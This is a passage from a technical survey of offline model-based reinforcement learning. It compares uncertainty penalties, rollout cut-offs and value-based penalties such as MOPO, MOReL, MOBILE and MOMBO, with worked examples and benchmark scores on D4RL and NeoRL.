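The largest pairwise difference between the ensemble members' predictions is 0.04 for the walking robot's ordinary stride and 2.0 for its push-off from a deep crouch. With a threshold of 0.1, the stride counts as known and keeps its full reward of 1.00, while the push-off leads to HALT. A soft penalty of λ = 1 on the standard deviation of the means instead lowers the stride's reward to 0.99 and the push-off's from 1.50 to 0.76.

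The difference matters most when the push-off is brief and leads somewhere better. Take again the single push-off into a familiar gait with a speed of 1.1, and let that gait have the same small uncertainty as the stride:

| Plan | Return in the model | Soft penalty, λ = 1 | Cut-off, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strides only | 100 | 98.6 | 100 |
| One push-off, then the faster gait | 110.4 | 108.3 | −97.5 |

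The soft penalty allows the passage for any λ below about 14. The cut-off rules it out for every κ, because even with κ = 0 the second plan earns only the push-off's reward of 1.5. If the model predicts the push-off correctly, the cut-off loses a tenth of the achievable return.

If the model is wrong, the soft penalty may be far too small. A 10% chance of a fall that ends all progress would lower expected return by about 11, but the penalty subtracts 0.74. A cut-off does not depend on setting the size of the penalty correctly, so it is the better choice when a single bad step can ruin everything that follows, while a soft penalty is better when the robot can recover from most surprises.

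A cut-off can also work even when the uncertainty estimate is the wrong size. After the full-torque lunge, the members' predictions differ by at most 0.2, so the soft penalty needed a λ of about 41 to make the lunge unattractive. But 0.2 exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the cut-off stops the lunge without reducing the stride's reward. The difficulty is now choosing the threshold instead of λ, because with a threshold of 0.3 the lunge would count as known and keep its full predicted reward.

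Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper. They set κ = 0, ended each episode at the first unknown state-action pair, and expressed each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 × | 3,246 | 3,028 |
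| No cut-off | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Up to a threshold of 1 ×, the pessimistic return stays below the real one, as it should in theory. Above that, the model becomes too optimistic and the real return falls. A very low threshold also hurts, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to rollouts ending abruptly and making the policy's training slow or noisy.

The size of κ hardly mattered on the locomotion tasks, as long as it was not negative. These tasks reward forward speed, so ending early already penalizes the policy by removing all later reward. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, ending early with κ = 0 would let the policy avoid further negative rewards, so it would seek unknown state-action pairs.

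Ending an episode with a penalty also gives the policy an incentive to stay in known states for as long as possible. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove that several pessimistic methods, including MOReL and MOPO, implicitly constrain the policy in this way. In their experiments, other offline methods learned good policies on many benchmark datasets even after they replaced all rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. This works only if the logged data favours good behaviour, for example because recording stopped whenever the robot was about to fall.

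### Ending the rollout without a punishment

A program can also stop simulating and keep the transitions up to that point. It then needs a value for the last state. Value learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′. If the rollout has stopped at s′ and no other transition starts near there, training uses Q(s′, a′) in the target but never corrects it. An overestimate then spreads to earlier states and makes the policy favour actions that lead to s′.

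Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that cutting rollouts short can ruin training even with a perfect model. They kept the rollouts short but replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removes all model error and so reduces every uncertainty penalty to zero. The score fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on Walker2d-medium and from 106.6 to 17.2 on Hopper-medium, but barely changed on HalfCheetah-medium. In a small test problem, learning recovered completely when they inserted the correct values at the affected states, which were only 0.4% of those seen in training. These rollouts had a fixed length, but stopping at the border of an uncertain region leaves uncorrected values in the same way. An online learner would eventually visit the border and find out what lies beyond it.

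*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) deals with this by skipping the value update where a rollout stops, so it neither treats the stop as the end of the episode nor estimates what would have followed. The method also keeps the policy close to the logged actions, so its results do not isolate the effect of stopping. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) applies a cut-off to a planner. The planner simulates many candidate walks and discards those with any step above an uncertainty threshold. If fewer than a fifth remain, it adds back the discarded walks with the lowest total uncertainty. It can therefore still act when every option is unfamiliar, whereas every action in MOReL would then lead to HALT.

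### Infoprop: a region and a budget

Infoprop is the most developed method for ending rollouts where the model is uncertain without also penalizing the reward. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) designed it to make long rollouts usable. It changes both how a rollout proceeds and when it stops.

In ordinary rollouts, the members' disagreement passes for randomness in the robot. Infoprop removes it in four steps, shown here for the push-off:

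1. It merges the members into one Gaussian, here with mean 1.00 and variance 0.04.
2. It draws a speed from a random member, say 2.00.
3. It pulls this speed towards the merged mean, keeping only a fraction K of the distance. K is the merged variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the members' means. Here K = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.544) = 0.07, and the speed becomes 1.07.
4. It adds random noise with variance (1 − K) × 0.04, or 0.037.

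Over many draws, the simulated speed has a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.584. For the stride, K is 0.995, so the drawn speed hardly changes and the added noise has a variance of only 0.0002.

The noise in the last step also measures the uncertainty about what the real robot would do, which Infoprop expresses as entropy in bits. At a resolution of 0.01 metres per second, the entropy is about 2.5 bits for the stride and 6.3 for the push-off. Infoprop sets two limits on entropy for each component of the state. A step counts as low-uncertainty if its entropy is no higher than the 99th percentile of the recorded transitions. The total over the whole rollout is limited to 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 1.5 bits, the limit is 150 bits, enough for 59 strides. MOReL doesn't limit the total, so small errors can add up undetected in regions it classes as known.

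The measure can miss disagreement between the members, because the added noise can never exceed the variance they predict, however much their means differ. If each member predicted a variance of 0.0001 for the push-off, the added noise would also be about 0.0001, less than for the ordinary stride, and the rollout would continue. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the members do not underestimate the system's noise, but they make this assumption only inside the region that the measure itself defines.

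Infoprop's published results come mainly from online learning. In the main experiments, the program retrained its model and generated new rollouts after every 250 steps on the simulated robot. On Hopper, its rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution of states, while two earlier methods used about 10 steps. Infoprop matched or outperformed both methods on four simulated bodies, but on a humanoid, learning became unstable late in training. On Hopper, tightening the region from 99% to 97% gave the most accurate rollouts but made returns unstable. Normalising the layers of the policy and value networks removed the instability.

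The robot experiments and safety filters in the 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues also collect new data while running. Both of Infoprop's limits can be computed from a fixed log, so the method could run offline, but the values at the border would then stay uncorrected.

Offline evidence for related rules is mixed. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* shortens rollouts while training the model itself on recorded data, which substantially reduces computation at similar accuracy. The offline method NEUBAY (Ni and colleagues) also stops its rollouts at an uncertainty threshold. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents TATU, which adds an uncertainty budget to MOPO. TATU keeps the soft penalty λu at every step and subtracts a further κ when the budget runs out.

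Adding TATU raised MOPO's average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 49.4 to 71.3. The score can depend heavily on the budget. On Hopper medium-replay, a budget of half the largest one-step uncertainty in the log scored 104.4, while a budget of one fifth scored 52.8. Much of the average gain could come from a poorly tuned baseline, since Sims and colleagues list scores for plain MOPO on the same twelve tasks that average 70.3.

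## How is the policy trained, and how well does it perform?

Most penalty methods fit the ensemble once, then alternate between simulating rollouts with a penalised reward and updating the policy on the results. On D4RL, the best of these methods now score slightly above the model-free methods they are compared with, which learn from the log without a dynamics model. MOPO has fallen behind, and it fails badly on some narrow datasets. Scores depend so heavily on the settings and the dataset version that many published comparisons are unreliable.

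### The training procedure

With the settings that Yu and colleagues used on D4RL, MOPO's program works as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 logged transitions and train seven dynamics models separately on the rest.
2. Keep the five models with the lowest error on the held-out transitions for generating rollouts. The models do not change after this step.
3. Draw a batch of states from the log. From each one, let the current policy choose an action, pick one of the five models at random, and sample the next state and reward from it. Repeat for h steps, where h is 1 or 5.
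4. Subtract λu(s, a) from each predicted reward and store the simulated transition. The estimate u uses all seven models. λ is 1 on eight of the twelve datasets and between 0.5 and 5 on the others.
5. Draw a training batch of 256 transitions, about 13 of them (5%) from the log and the rest from the simulated store.
6. Update the value function and the policy on this batch with soft actor-critic.
7. Go back to step 3 with the new policy. After a fixed number of rounds, stop and keep the last policy.

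Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard model-free algorithm that can learn from stored transitions, whichever policy produced them. It keeps two estimates of Q and moves both towards the target

y = r̃ + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here r̃ is the stored reward, which includes the penalty if the transition is simulated, and a′ is an action sampled from the current policy in s′. Using the lower of the two estimates counters value overestimation. The last term, with weight α, rewards randomness in the policy. SAC then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q.

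For the walking robot's ordinary stride, MOPO's penalised reward is 0.80 when λ = 1. If the two estimates for the next step are 80 and 82 and α is negligible, SAC uses the smaller estimate, so the target is 0.80 + 0.99 × 80 = 80. The learned value settles near 80, although the true value of steady walking is 100. SAC needs no changes because the penalty is already in the rewards.

Logged transitions keep their recorded rewards without a penalty. In one test, Yu and colleagues trained MBPO, the unpenalised online method that MOPO builds on, with 5% logged data in each batch and with none, and the share made little difference. Training without logged data scored higher on 6 of the 12 datasets, and the two scores were within one standard deviation of each other on 9 of the 12. Ni and colleagues found that 5% often worked poorly for their method NEUBAY, which has no penalty, and they tuned the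 share between 5% and 95% for each dataset. They describe a large share of logged data as a mild safeguard against trusting the model too much.

MOReL follows the same general steps but uses its cut-off instead of the soft penalty. It updates the policy with natural policy gradient, an algorithm that limits how much the policy's action probabilities change in each update. It can also start from a policy that imitates the logged actions.

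Deciding when to stop training is harder offline than online, because nobody can measure each policy's return on the real system and keep the best one. Yu and colleagues report the policy from the last round. Kidambi and colleagues average the scores of the last 100 rounds, and Lu and colleagues average the last 10 of 1,000. All three rules avoid choosing a round that scored well by chance, but Lu and colleagues note that some earlier papers don't make their procedure clear.

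### MOPO's first results

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve D4RL v0 datasets. The table averages the scores over the three simulated bodies. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. BEAR and BRAC-v are model-free methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy.

| Dataset type (v0) | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | Behaviour cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
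| Medium | 29.4 | 15.3 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| Medium-replay | 53.2 | 39.8 | 20.5 | 24.1 | 15.9 |
| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 24.4 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 37.6 |
| All twelve | 36.7 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 30.0 |

MOPO's clearest success was on medium-replay data (which Yu and colleagues call "mixed"), where it had the highest score on all three bodies. On medium data, both BEAR and BRAC-v beat it on average. Yu and colleagues suspect that the single half-trained policy behind this data takes too narrow a range of actions for the model to generalise well. For such data, they suggest constraining the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy.

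The paper's text also describes MOPO as strongest on most medium-expert datasets, but its scores are the highest only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper medium-expert it scored 23.7, against 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for behaviour cloning. Half of that dataset comes from an expert, so plain imitation works very well. The penalty, at the strength used, seems to have done more harm than good.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

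Yu and colleagues compared their penalties on the cheetah-jump and angled-ant tasks, which also test whether a penalised policy can go beyond the logged behaviour. The logs contain all the data from a million steps of online SAC training on ordinary running. For the jump, the new reward adds 15 times the cheetah's height above its starting position. The table compares MOPO's average return with the best episode in the log under the new reward.

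| Task | Best logged episode | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jump | 1,809 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 1,070 ± 232 |
| Ant at 30 degrees | 2,312 | 2,531 ± 137 | 14 ± 66 | 2,333 ± 139 |

On the jumping task, no model-free method reached the best logged return, and MOPO more than doubled it. This is strong evidence that a policy trained with a penalty can still learn new behaviour. The ant result is weaker evidence, because MOPO's lead over the best model-free method is about the size of the variation between training runs.

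For both tasks, Yu and colleagues changed step 3 of the procedure to use random actions in the rollouts instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. They suggest that random actions explore unfamiliar states more widely. The tasks therefore test the penalty with a different way of generating data. The ant rollouts were also 25 steps long instead of 5.

MOPO lost its ability to generalise as the ant's new direction moved further from the logged one. At 45 degrees, it averaged 2,571 against a best logged return of 3,169. At 60 degrees it averaged 841 against 1,954, and at 90 degrees it averaged −503 against 839.

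Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO in a simulator of HIV treatment, where the policy sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO scored 13,485, above BEAR's 11,709 but below the best logged episode (15,986) and SAC trained online (25,716). The log covered only the first 200,000 steps of online training, so it may have contained little data on the better treatments.

### MOReL and the collapse of unpenalised training

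Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on 20 datasets of their own. Each contained a million steps from a partly trained policy, and most had added noise or random actions. MOReL had the best average on 12 of the datasets. These were all five for Hopper, all five for the ant, and two of the five for Walker2d. It did not have the best average on any HalfCheetah dataset.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy in the learned model with no safeguard. At first it did about as well as the model-free methods BCQ and BEAR, but after a few hundred policy updates its return in the real environment could drop quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They interpret this drop as the policy exploiting the model. MOReL's return rose almost steadily. Choosing when to stop training matters so much offline because, without real trials, an engineer would have no direct sign of when the decline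 began.

On D4RL, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the logged data.

| Body | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |

Hopper accounts for two thirds of MOReL's lead over MOPO, and the dataset versions also differ most on Hopper. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's scores come from the v2 data, which contain better Hopper trajectories, while MOPO's come from v0. This made the comparison unfair to MOPO. When other researchers later retrained MOPO on v2, it averaged 70.3, about six points above MOReL.

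Even with equal data, the scores would not show whether a cut-off is better than a soft penalty. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's code differs from its paper in several ways, including a different policy network, a fixed reward formula instead of a learned one, and a minimum rollout length that the paper does not mention. They conclude that MOReL's advantage could come from its policy training or its model design, and that the cut-off might even have hurt its performance.

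### How much depends on the settings

Lu and colleagues kept MOPO's model and policy training and varied the settings related to uncertainty. Their experiments on D4RL v0 suggest that MOPO's weak early scores came largely from poor settings.

MOPO took its ensemble size of seven from MBPO, which gives no reason for the number. Lu and colleagues found no single best size. Adding models improved the match between spread and error in some cases and worsened it in others, depending on the body, the dataset and the estimator. Ni and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from more models in NEUBAY, which uses 100. Its average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 71.6 with 20 models and to 65.9 with 5. But NEUBAY runs much longer rollouts, so the result may not apply to MOPO.

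Rollout length had a more consistent effect. Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts usually helped when combined with a larger penalty, contrary to the usual advice to keep them short. Model error can spike during a rollout and then fall again, so a strong penalty can discourage the inaccurate steps while the policy still learns from the rest. Longer rollouts also give the policy more data on the states that its own actions lead to.

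To test this advice without tuning for each dataset, they used ten models, 20-step rollouts and the total ensemble standard deviation as the penalty on every dataset. The program adjusted λ during training to bring the average penalty to a fixed target of 1, so λ could differ between datasets without anyone choosing it. They then searched for the best settings for each dataset with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try.

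| | MOPO's settings | One shared setting | Searched for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 10 | 6 to 13 |
| Rollout length | 1 or 5 | 20 | 5 to 47 |
| Penalty | largest predicted standard deviation | ensemble standard deviation | ensemble standard deviation or variance on 9 of 12 |
| λ | 0.5 to 5 | automatic | 0.21 to 39 |
| Average score, D4RL v0 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 65.2 |

The shared setting improved the average score by 43%, even though Yu and colleagues had tuned MOPO for each dataset. Choosing the better of two shared settings on each dataset raised the average to 57.8, and the full search raised it to 65.2, almost twice the original. The searched settings gave statistically significant gains on 9 of the 12 datasets. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 on Hopper-medium-expert, with 43-step rollouts and λ = 39, and from −0.1 to 79.7 on Walker2d-medium, with 14-step rollouts and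 λ = 5.3. It fell slightly on HalfCheetah-random and HalfCheetah-medium.

The 49.0 is the most relevant of these figures for strictly offline control because it was obtained without choosing settings separately for each dataset. The search took about 200 hours per dataset on one graphics card, and it was not strictly offline because each trial was evaluated in the true simulator. Picking the better of two settings also relies on the simulator, but for fewer trials.

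### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly report results on D4RL v2, and many add NeoRL, a benchmark designed to resemble real data collection more closely. According to *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), NeoRL's data is narrow because it comes from more conservative policies, and each task has datasets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories. Its locomotion tasks use the same three bodies, with data from low-, medium- and high-quality policies.

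The newest results on both benchmarks come from Ni and colleagues; Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*; and Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who call their method PSPO, in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. The D4RL column gives the average over the same twelve locomotion datasets as before (v2), and the NeoRL column gives the average over nine datasets, which Chen and colleagues label v3.

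| Method | Type | D4RL v2 | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | model-free | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| EPQ | model-free | 75.5 | – |
| EDAC | model-free | 76.0 | – |
| MOReL | model with cut-off | 64.4 | – |
| MOPO, retrained | model with penalty | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | model with penalty | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| VIPO with MOBILE | model with penalty | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| NEUBAY | model, no penalty | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| PSPO | model, no penalty | 84.0 | – |

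Across the 18 datasets in the PSPO paper, PSPO averages 91.2 and EPQ averages 85.4. The table includes only the twelve datasets that the other papers also use. These are presumably v2, because the PSPO paper's CQL scores are identical to those in the v2 tables.

MOBILE subtracts a penalty based on how much the models disagree about the value of the next state, rather than about the state itself. Its ten-point lead over MOPO on D4RL therefore supports the penalty approach in general, but not MOPO's particular formula. Ni and colleagues list four more conservative model-based methods with averages between 76.9 and 81.5.

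VIPO changes only how the model is trained. It estimates the behaviour policy's value once directly from the log and once with the model's predictions, and adds the difference to the model's training loss, because the two estimates should agree if the model is accurate. On held-out transitions, Chen and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.121 for VIPO's model, against 0.173 for a model trained in the usual way. Replacing the original model with VIPO's raised MOPO's D4RL average from 70.3 to 74.4 and MOBILE's from 80.0 to 83.6. On NeoRL, the same change raised MOBILE's average by 12.6 points, so on narrow data a better model can matter as much as a better penalty.

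Chen and colleagues also checked whether MOPO's uncertainty estimate reacts to missing data. They chose 1,000 transitions from Walker2d medium-replay, removed a growing share of the roughly 50,000 transitions near them, and retrained the models each time. The uncertainty estimate there should have risen as data were removed. It rose steadily with VIPO's models but hardly changed with MOPO's. This supports the objection that MOPO's penalty measures predicted noise and only indirectly measures a lack of data.

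MOPO's score on Walker2d medium-replay rose from 39.0 in the 2020 paper to 85.6 when it was retrained on v2 of the benchmark in the same experiment. The extra data may explain much of the gain, since the v2 log has 301,698 transitions, three times as many as the original release.

### Penalty methods against model-free ones

On D4RL v2, MOBILE leads the best model-free method in the table by 4 points, and VIPO with MOBILE leads it by 7.6. These leads are modest, and the evidence for them is uneven. CQL and EDAC date from 2020 and 2021, so the newest model-based methods are often compared with old model-free ones. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by the policy's final performance in the true environment and reported the best results, a practice they describe as common.

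Copied scores are another weakness. The v2 table by Chen and colleagues lists an average of 54.6 for the model-free method TD3+BC, but the Hopper-medium entry is 99.5, the published v0 score, so the average probably mixes versions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* took most of its comparison scores from earlier papers but reran one model-based method, EMPO, with the official code and settings. EMPO scored far below its published results, which the paper calls "severely questionable". *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* reran five methods, including CQL, MOPO and MOBILE, in one code library, which removes some of these differences.

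The type of data matters more than small differences in average score. On NeoRL, MOPO nearly matches CQL on HalfCheetah, averaging 56.1 to CQL's 56.7, but it averages 6.2 to CQL's 52.4 on Hopper and 23.2 to CQL's 59.1 on Walker2d. A likely reason is that a fall ends the episode in Hopper and Walker2d but not in HalfCheetah, so one undetected model error in those two tasks can end the episode early. These results favour CQL over MOPO when the log is narrow and the machine can fall. MOBILE's NeoRL average is 4.6 points higher than CQL's, but CQL scores higher on Hopper-medium, at 64.5 to MOBILE's 51.1.

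Penalty methods do worse on some tasks other than locomotion. Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO for a simulated robot hand that turns a pen or uses a hammer, using D4RL v0 data that come partly from human demonstrations. CQL outscored it on five of the six datasets, including 107.0 to 50.6 on the pen task with expert data. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and receives a reward only at the goal, MOBILE scored zero on all six datasets that Chen and colleagues report. LEQ, a model-based method that makes its value estimates cautious without explicitly measuring uncertainty, averaged 61.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of learning an accurate model for such long tasks, where small errors accumulate during planning and rewards are rare.

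The main benchmark tasks also have almost no randomness. Lin and colleagues tested PSPO on a currency-trading task in which exchange rates moved randomly and 80% of the logged actions were to hold. They report that MOPO and the other existing methods struggled to converge there.

Model-based training also takes more computing time. On the same graphics card, Lin and colleagues measured 26 to 112 milliseconds per training step for three model-based methods and 7 to 11 for two model-free ones. They did not time MOPO. For a controller that trains once on a fixed log, the extra time is usually minor compared with the risk of a poor policy.

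## Should the penalty measure uncertainty about the next state or about the long-run value?

An error in a predicted next state matters only if it changes the reward that follows. How much two possible next states differ can be a poor guide to how much their long-run values differ, because very different states can have the same value and nearly identical ones can have very different values. Penalties computed from the predicted states alone, such as MOPO's and MOReL's, cannot distinguish these cases. MOBILE and several later methods therefore penalise disagreement about long-run value, and they score higher on D4RL. But Sims and colleagues give evidence that on this benchmark both kinds of penalty mainly compensate for a different problem, caused by training a value function on short rollouts.

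### A wide disagreement that costs nothing

Suppose five dynamics models predict the walking robot's posture after two different steps. After one step, their predictions differ widely on the angle of the trailing foot, which the robot can correct in its next stride. After the other, they differ slightly on how far the robot leans, but the lean is close to 20 degrees, the angle beyond which the robot falls. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

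| | Foot angle | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (degrees) | −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 | 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 |
| Spread of the predictions | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Values of the predicted states | 99, 100, 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 |
| Spread of the values | 0.49 | 49 |
| Average estimate of Q, no penalty | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Minus the spread of the predictions | 92.5 | 60.3 |
| Minus the spread of the discounted values | 99.1 | 11.9 |

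The penalty on uncertainty about the next state subtracts 7.1 from the harmless step and 0.14 from the dangerous one, and a larger λ only widens that gap. The penalty on uncertainty about the long-run value subtracts 0.5 from the harmless step and 48.5 from the dangerous one.

Yu and colleagues did not know the true value function, so when deriving MOPO's penalty they replaced G, the error in the average value of the next state, with a distance between distributions. A value-based penalty instead estimates G with the learned value function, so it depends on how accurate that function is. If no logged walk contains a fall, the value network may assign about 100 to a lean of 20.2 degrees too, and the penalty on the dangerous step then disappears.

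### MOBILE

Before MOBILE, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) had already used disagreement about value as a sign of uncertainty in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, with only one model and one value function. They compared the learned value of a state with estimates from simulating one step, two steps and so on before applying the value function. These estimates agree if the model and the value function are both accurate. Filos and colleagues point out that noise that doesn't affect reward doesn't affect this signal either, though it does affect disagreement between predicted states. The signal would probably work less well in training like MOPO's, which fits the value function to the model's own rollouts, so the two come to agree even where the model is wrong.

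Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare several models instead. For each simulated state and action, their method MOBILE does the following:

1. The dynamics models predict next states s′.
2. The current policy picks an action a′ in each of them, and the value network gives Q(s′, a′).
3. Each prediction yields one estimate of the value of the original action, r + γQ(s′, a′), known as a Bellman estimate.
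4. The program subtracts a multiple of the spread of these estimates from the training target.

MOPO can compute its penalty once and store it with the transition. MOBILE has to recompute its penalty because it depends on Q, which changes throughout training, and the extra network passes add about 14% to the running time.

According to Sun and colleagues, the ideal penalty is the Bellman error, which is the gap between the value estimate under the model and the estimate under the true dynamics. They call next-state penalties loose bounds on this error and found that their own measure was significantly closer to it. However, when models share a mistake, as all five do about the full-torque lunge, their value estimates are also nearly equal.

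### The pessimistic value iteration bound

The theory behind these methods comes from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, which analyses an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. Take episodes of H steps without discounting. Let V̂ be the program's estimate of the value from the next step onwards. For each state and action, write B̂V̂ for the reward plus the average of V̂ over the next state as estimated from the log, and BV̂ for the same quantity under the true dynamics. A penalty Γ is valid if

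|B̂V̂(s, a) − BV̂(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state, action and step

with probability at least 1 − ξ. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it sets Q̂ = B̂V̂ − Γ, clips the result to the range of possible returns, and picks the action with the highest Q̂. If Γ is valid, the learned policy π̂ and the best policy π* satisfy

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 E[ Σ Γ(s, a) ], averaged over the walks of π* on the real system

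To see why, let e = BV̂ − Q̂, the amount by which Q̂ is too low. Because Γ covers the error in B̂V̂, e lies between 0 and 2Γ. The loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most the sum of e along the best policy's walks minus the sum of e along the learned policy's walks. The second sum is never negative, so the loss is at most the sum of 2Γ along the best policy's walks.

Without the penalty, e can be negative wherever the learned policy goes, because the policy is drawn to estimates that are too high. The paper calls this spurious correlation. For example, suppose a log contains 10,000 tries of a good action worth 1 and a single try of each of 100 bad actions worth 0, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every recorded reward. The luckiest bad action has a recorded reward of about 2.5, so a learner that chooses the highest average picks it. Subtracting a penalty of 3.5/√n, where n is the number of tries,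 leaves the good action with 0.965 and the luckiest bad one with about −1.0. With a probability of about 95%, this penalty is at least as large as the error in each of the 101 averages, and the theorem then limits the loss to 2 × 0.035 = 0.07, however many bad actions there are.

MOPO's theorem has the same factor of 2, but its penalty u must bound a distance that allows for every possible value function. Γ only has to cover the error for V̂, the value function the program computed. The foot angle in the example therefore needs a large u but only a tiny Γ.

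There is a similar gain in statistical theory for systems with few states. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a worst-case penalty of about H/√n with one that replaces H by the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. With H = 100 and n = 100, the worst-case penalty is 10 for every action. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the second penalty is 0.05, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

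*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* constructs a valid Γ for some larger problems too, those whose rewards and dynamics are linear in a known set of features. If the log covers the best policy's trajectories well enough, the loss shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of logged episodes. MOBILE uses neural networks, which do not meet these conditions, so it follows the form of the theorem but the guarantee does not apply.

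### MOMBO: spread without sampling

MOBILE estimates the spread from about ten sampled next states. Even for a normal distribution, a standard deviation computed from ten samples is typically off by about a quarter, so the same state and action receive a different penalty at each update. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this randomness slows training. Their method, MOMBO, passes the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the value network layer by layer.

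A layer with weights w and bias b turns input means μ and variances σ² into

mean = Σ wμ + b, variance = Σ w²σ²

The next operation in the network, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. For a normally distributed input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has

mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

variance = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − mean²

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. MOMBO treats the output as normal again and continues with the next layer.

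Suppose the predicted speed has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04, and a unit in the network has weight 2 and bias −2. The first formula gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.16. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.23. At the end of the network, the program has a mean μ_Q and a standard deviation σ_Q for the next value, and trains on the target

r + γμ_Q − βγσ_Q

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This takes about two passes through the network instead of ten.

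The calculation treats the units in a layer as independent. If two units have the same uncertain value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true variance is 0, but the formula gives twice the variance of either unit. Akgül and colleagues accept this error because tracking the dependence takes far more computation, which grows with the square of the number of units, and they judge the benefit too small to justify it.

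They also derive a loss bound for MOMBO and one for sampling-based methods, and find MOMBO's much tighter. Neither is strong evidence of safety. The sampling bound shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, even if the model is badly wrong, so it can only account for the error in computing the target from the model's predictions. MOMBO's bound similarly measures how well moment matching approximates that calculation, but multiplies the error by twice the episode length and by weight norms that they say are in the low hundreds.

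The experiments are more useful, because Akgül and colleagues measured how often each penalty was at least as large as the Bellman error. They checked this on the states that the trained policies visited in ten test episodes. The table averages the results over the twelve D4RL v2 datasets.

| | MOPO | MOBILE | MOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 67.6 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| Average score during training | 57.5 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
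| Share of steps where the penalty covers the error | 6% | 33% | 41% |

MOMBO learned faster than MOBILE but ended at the same level. The theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error at every state and action, and even the best of the three penalties met this condition on fewer than half the steps. The value-based penalties met it much more often than MOPO's, consistent with what Sun and colleagues reported, but still too rarely for the theorem's guarantee to explain their good scores. A larger coefficient would make each penalty cover the error on more steps, but would also make the policy more conservative.

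Akgül and colleagues also compared the methods on logs in which 1% of the data came from an expert or half-trained policy and 99% from a random one. They used one penalty coefficient for all three methods, which is closer to strictly offline practice than tuning it on each dataset. MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

### Training the model on value: VIPO

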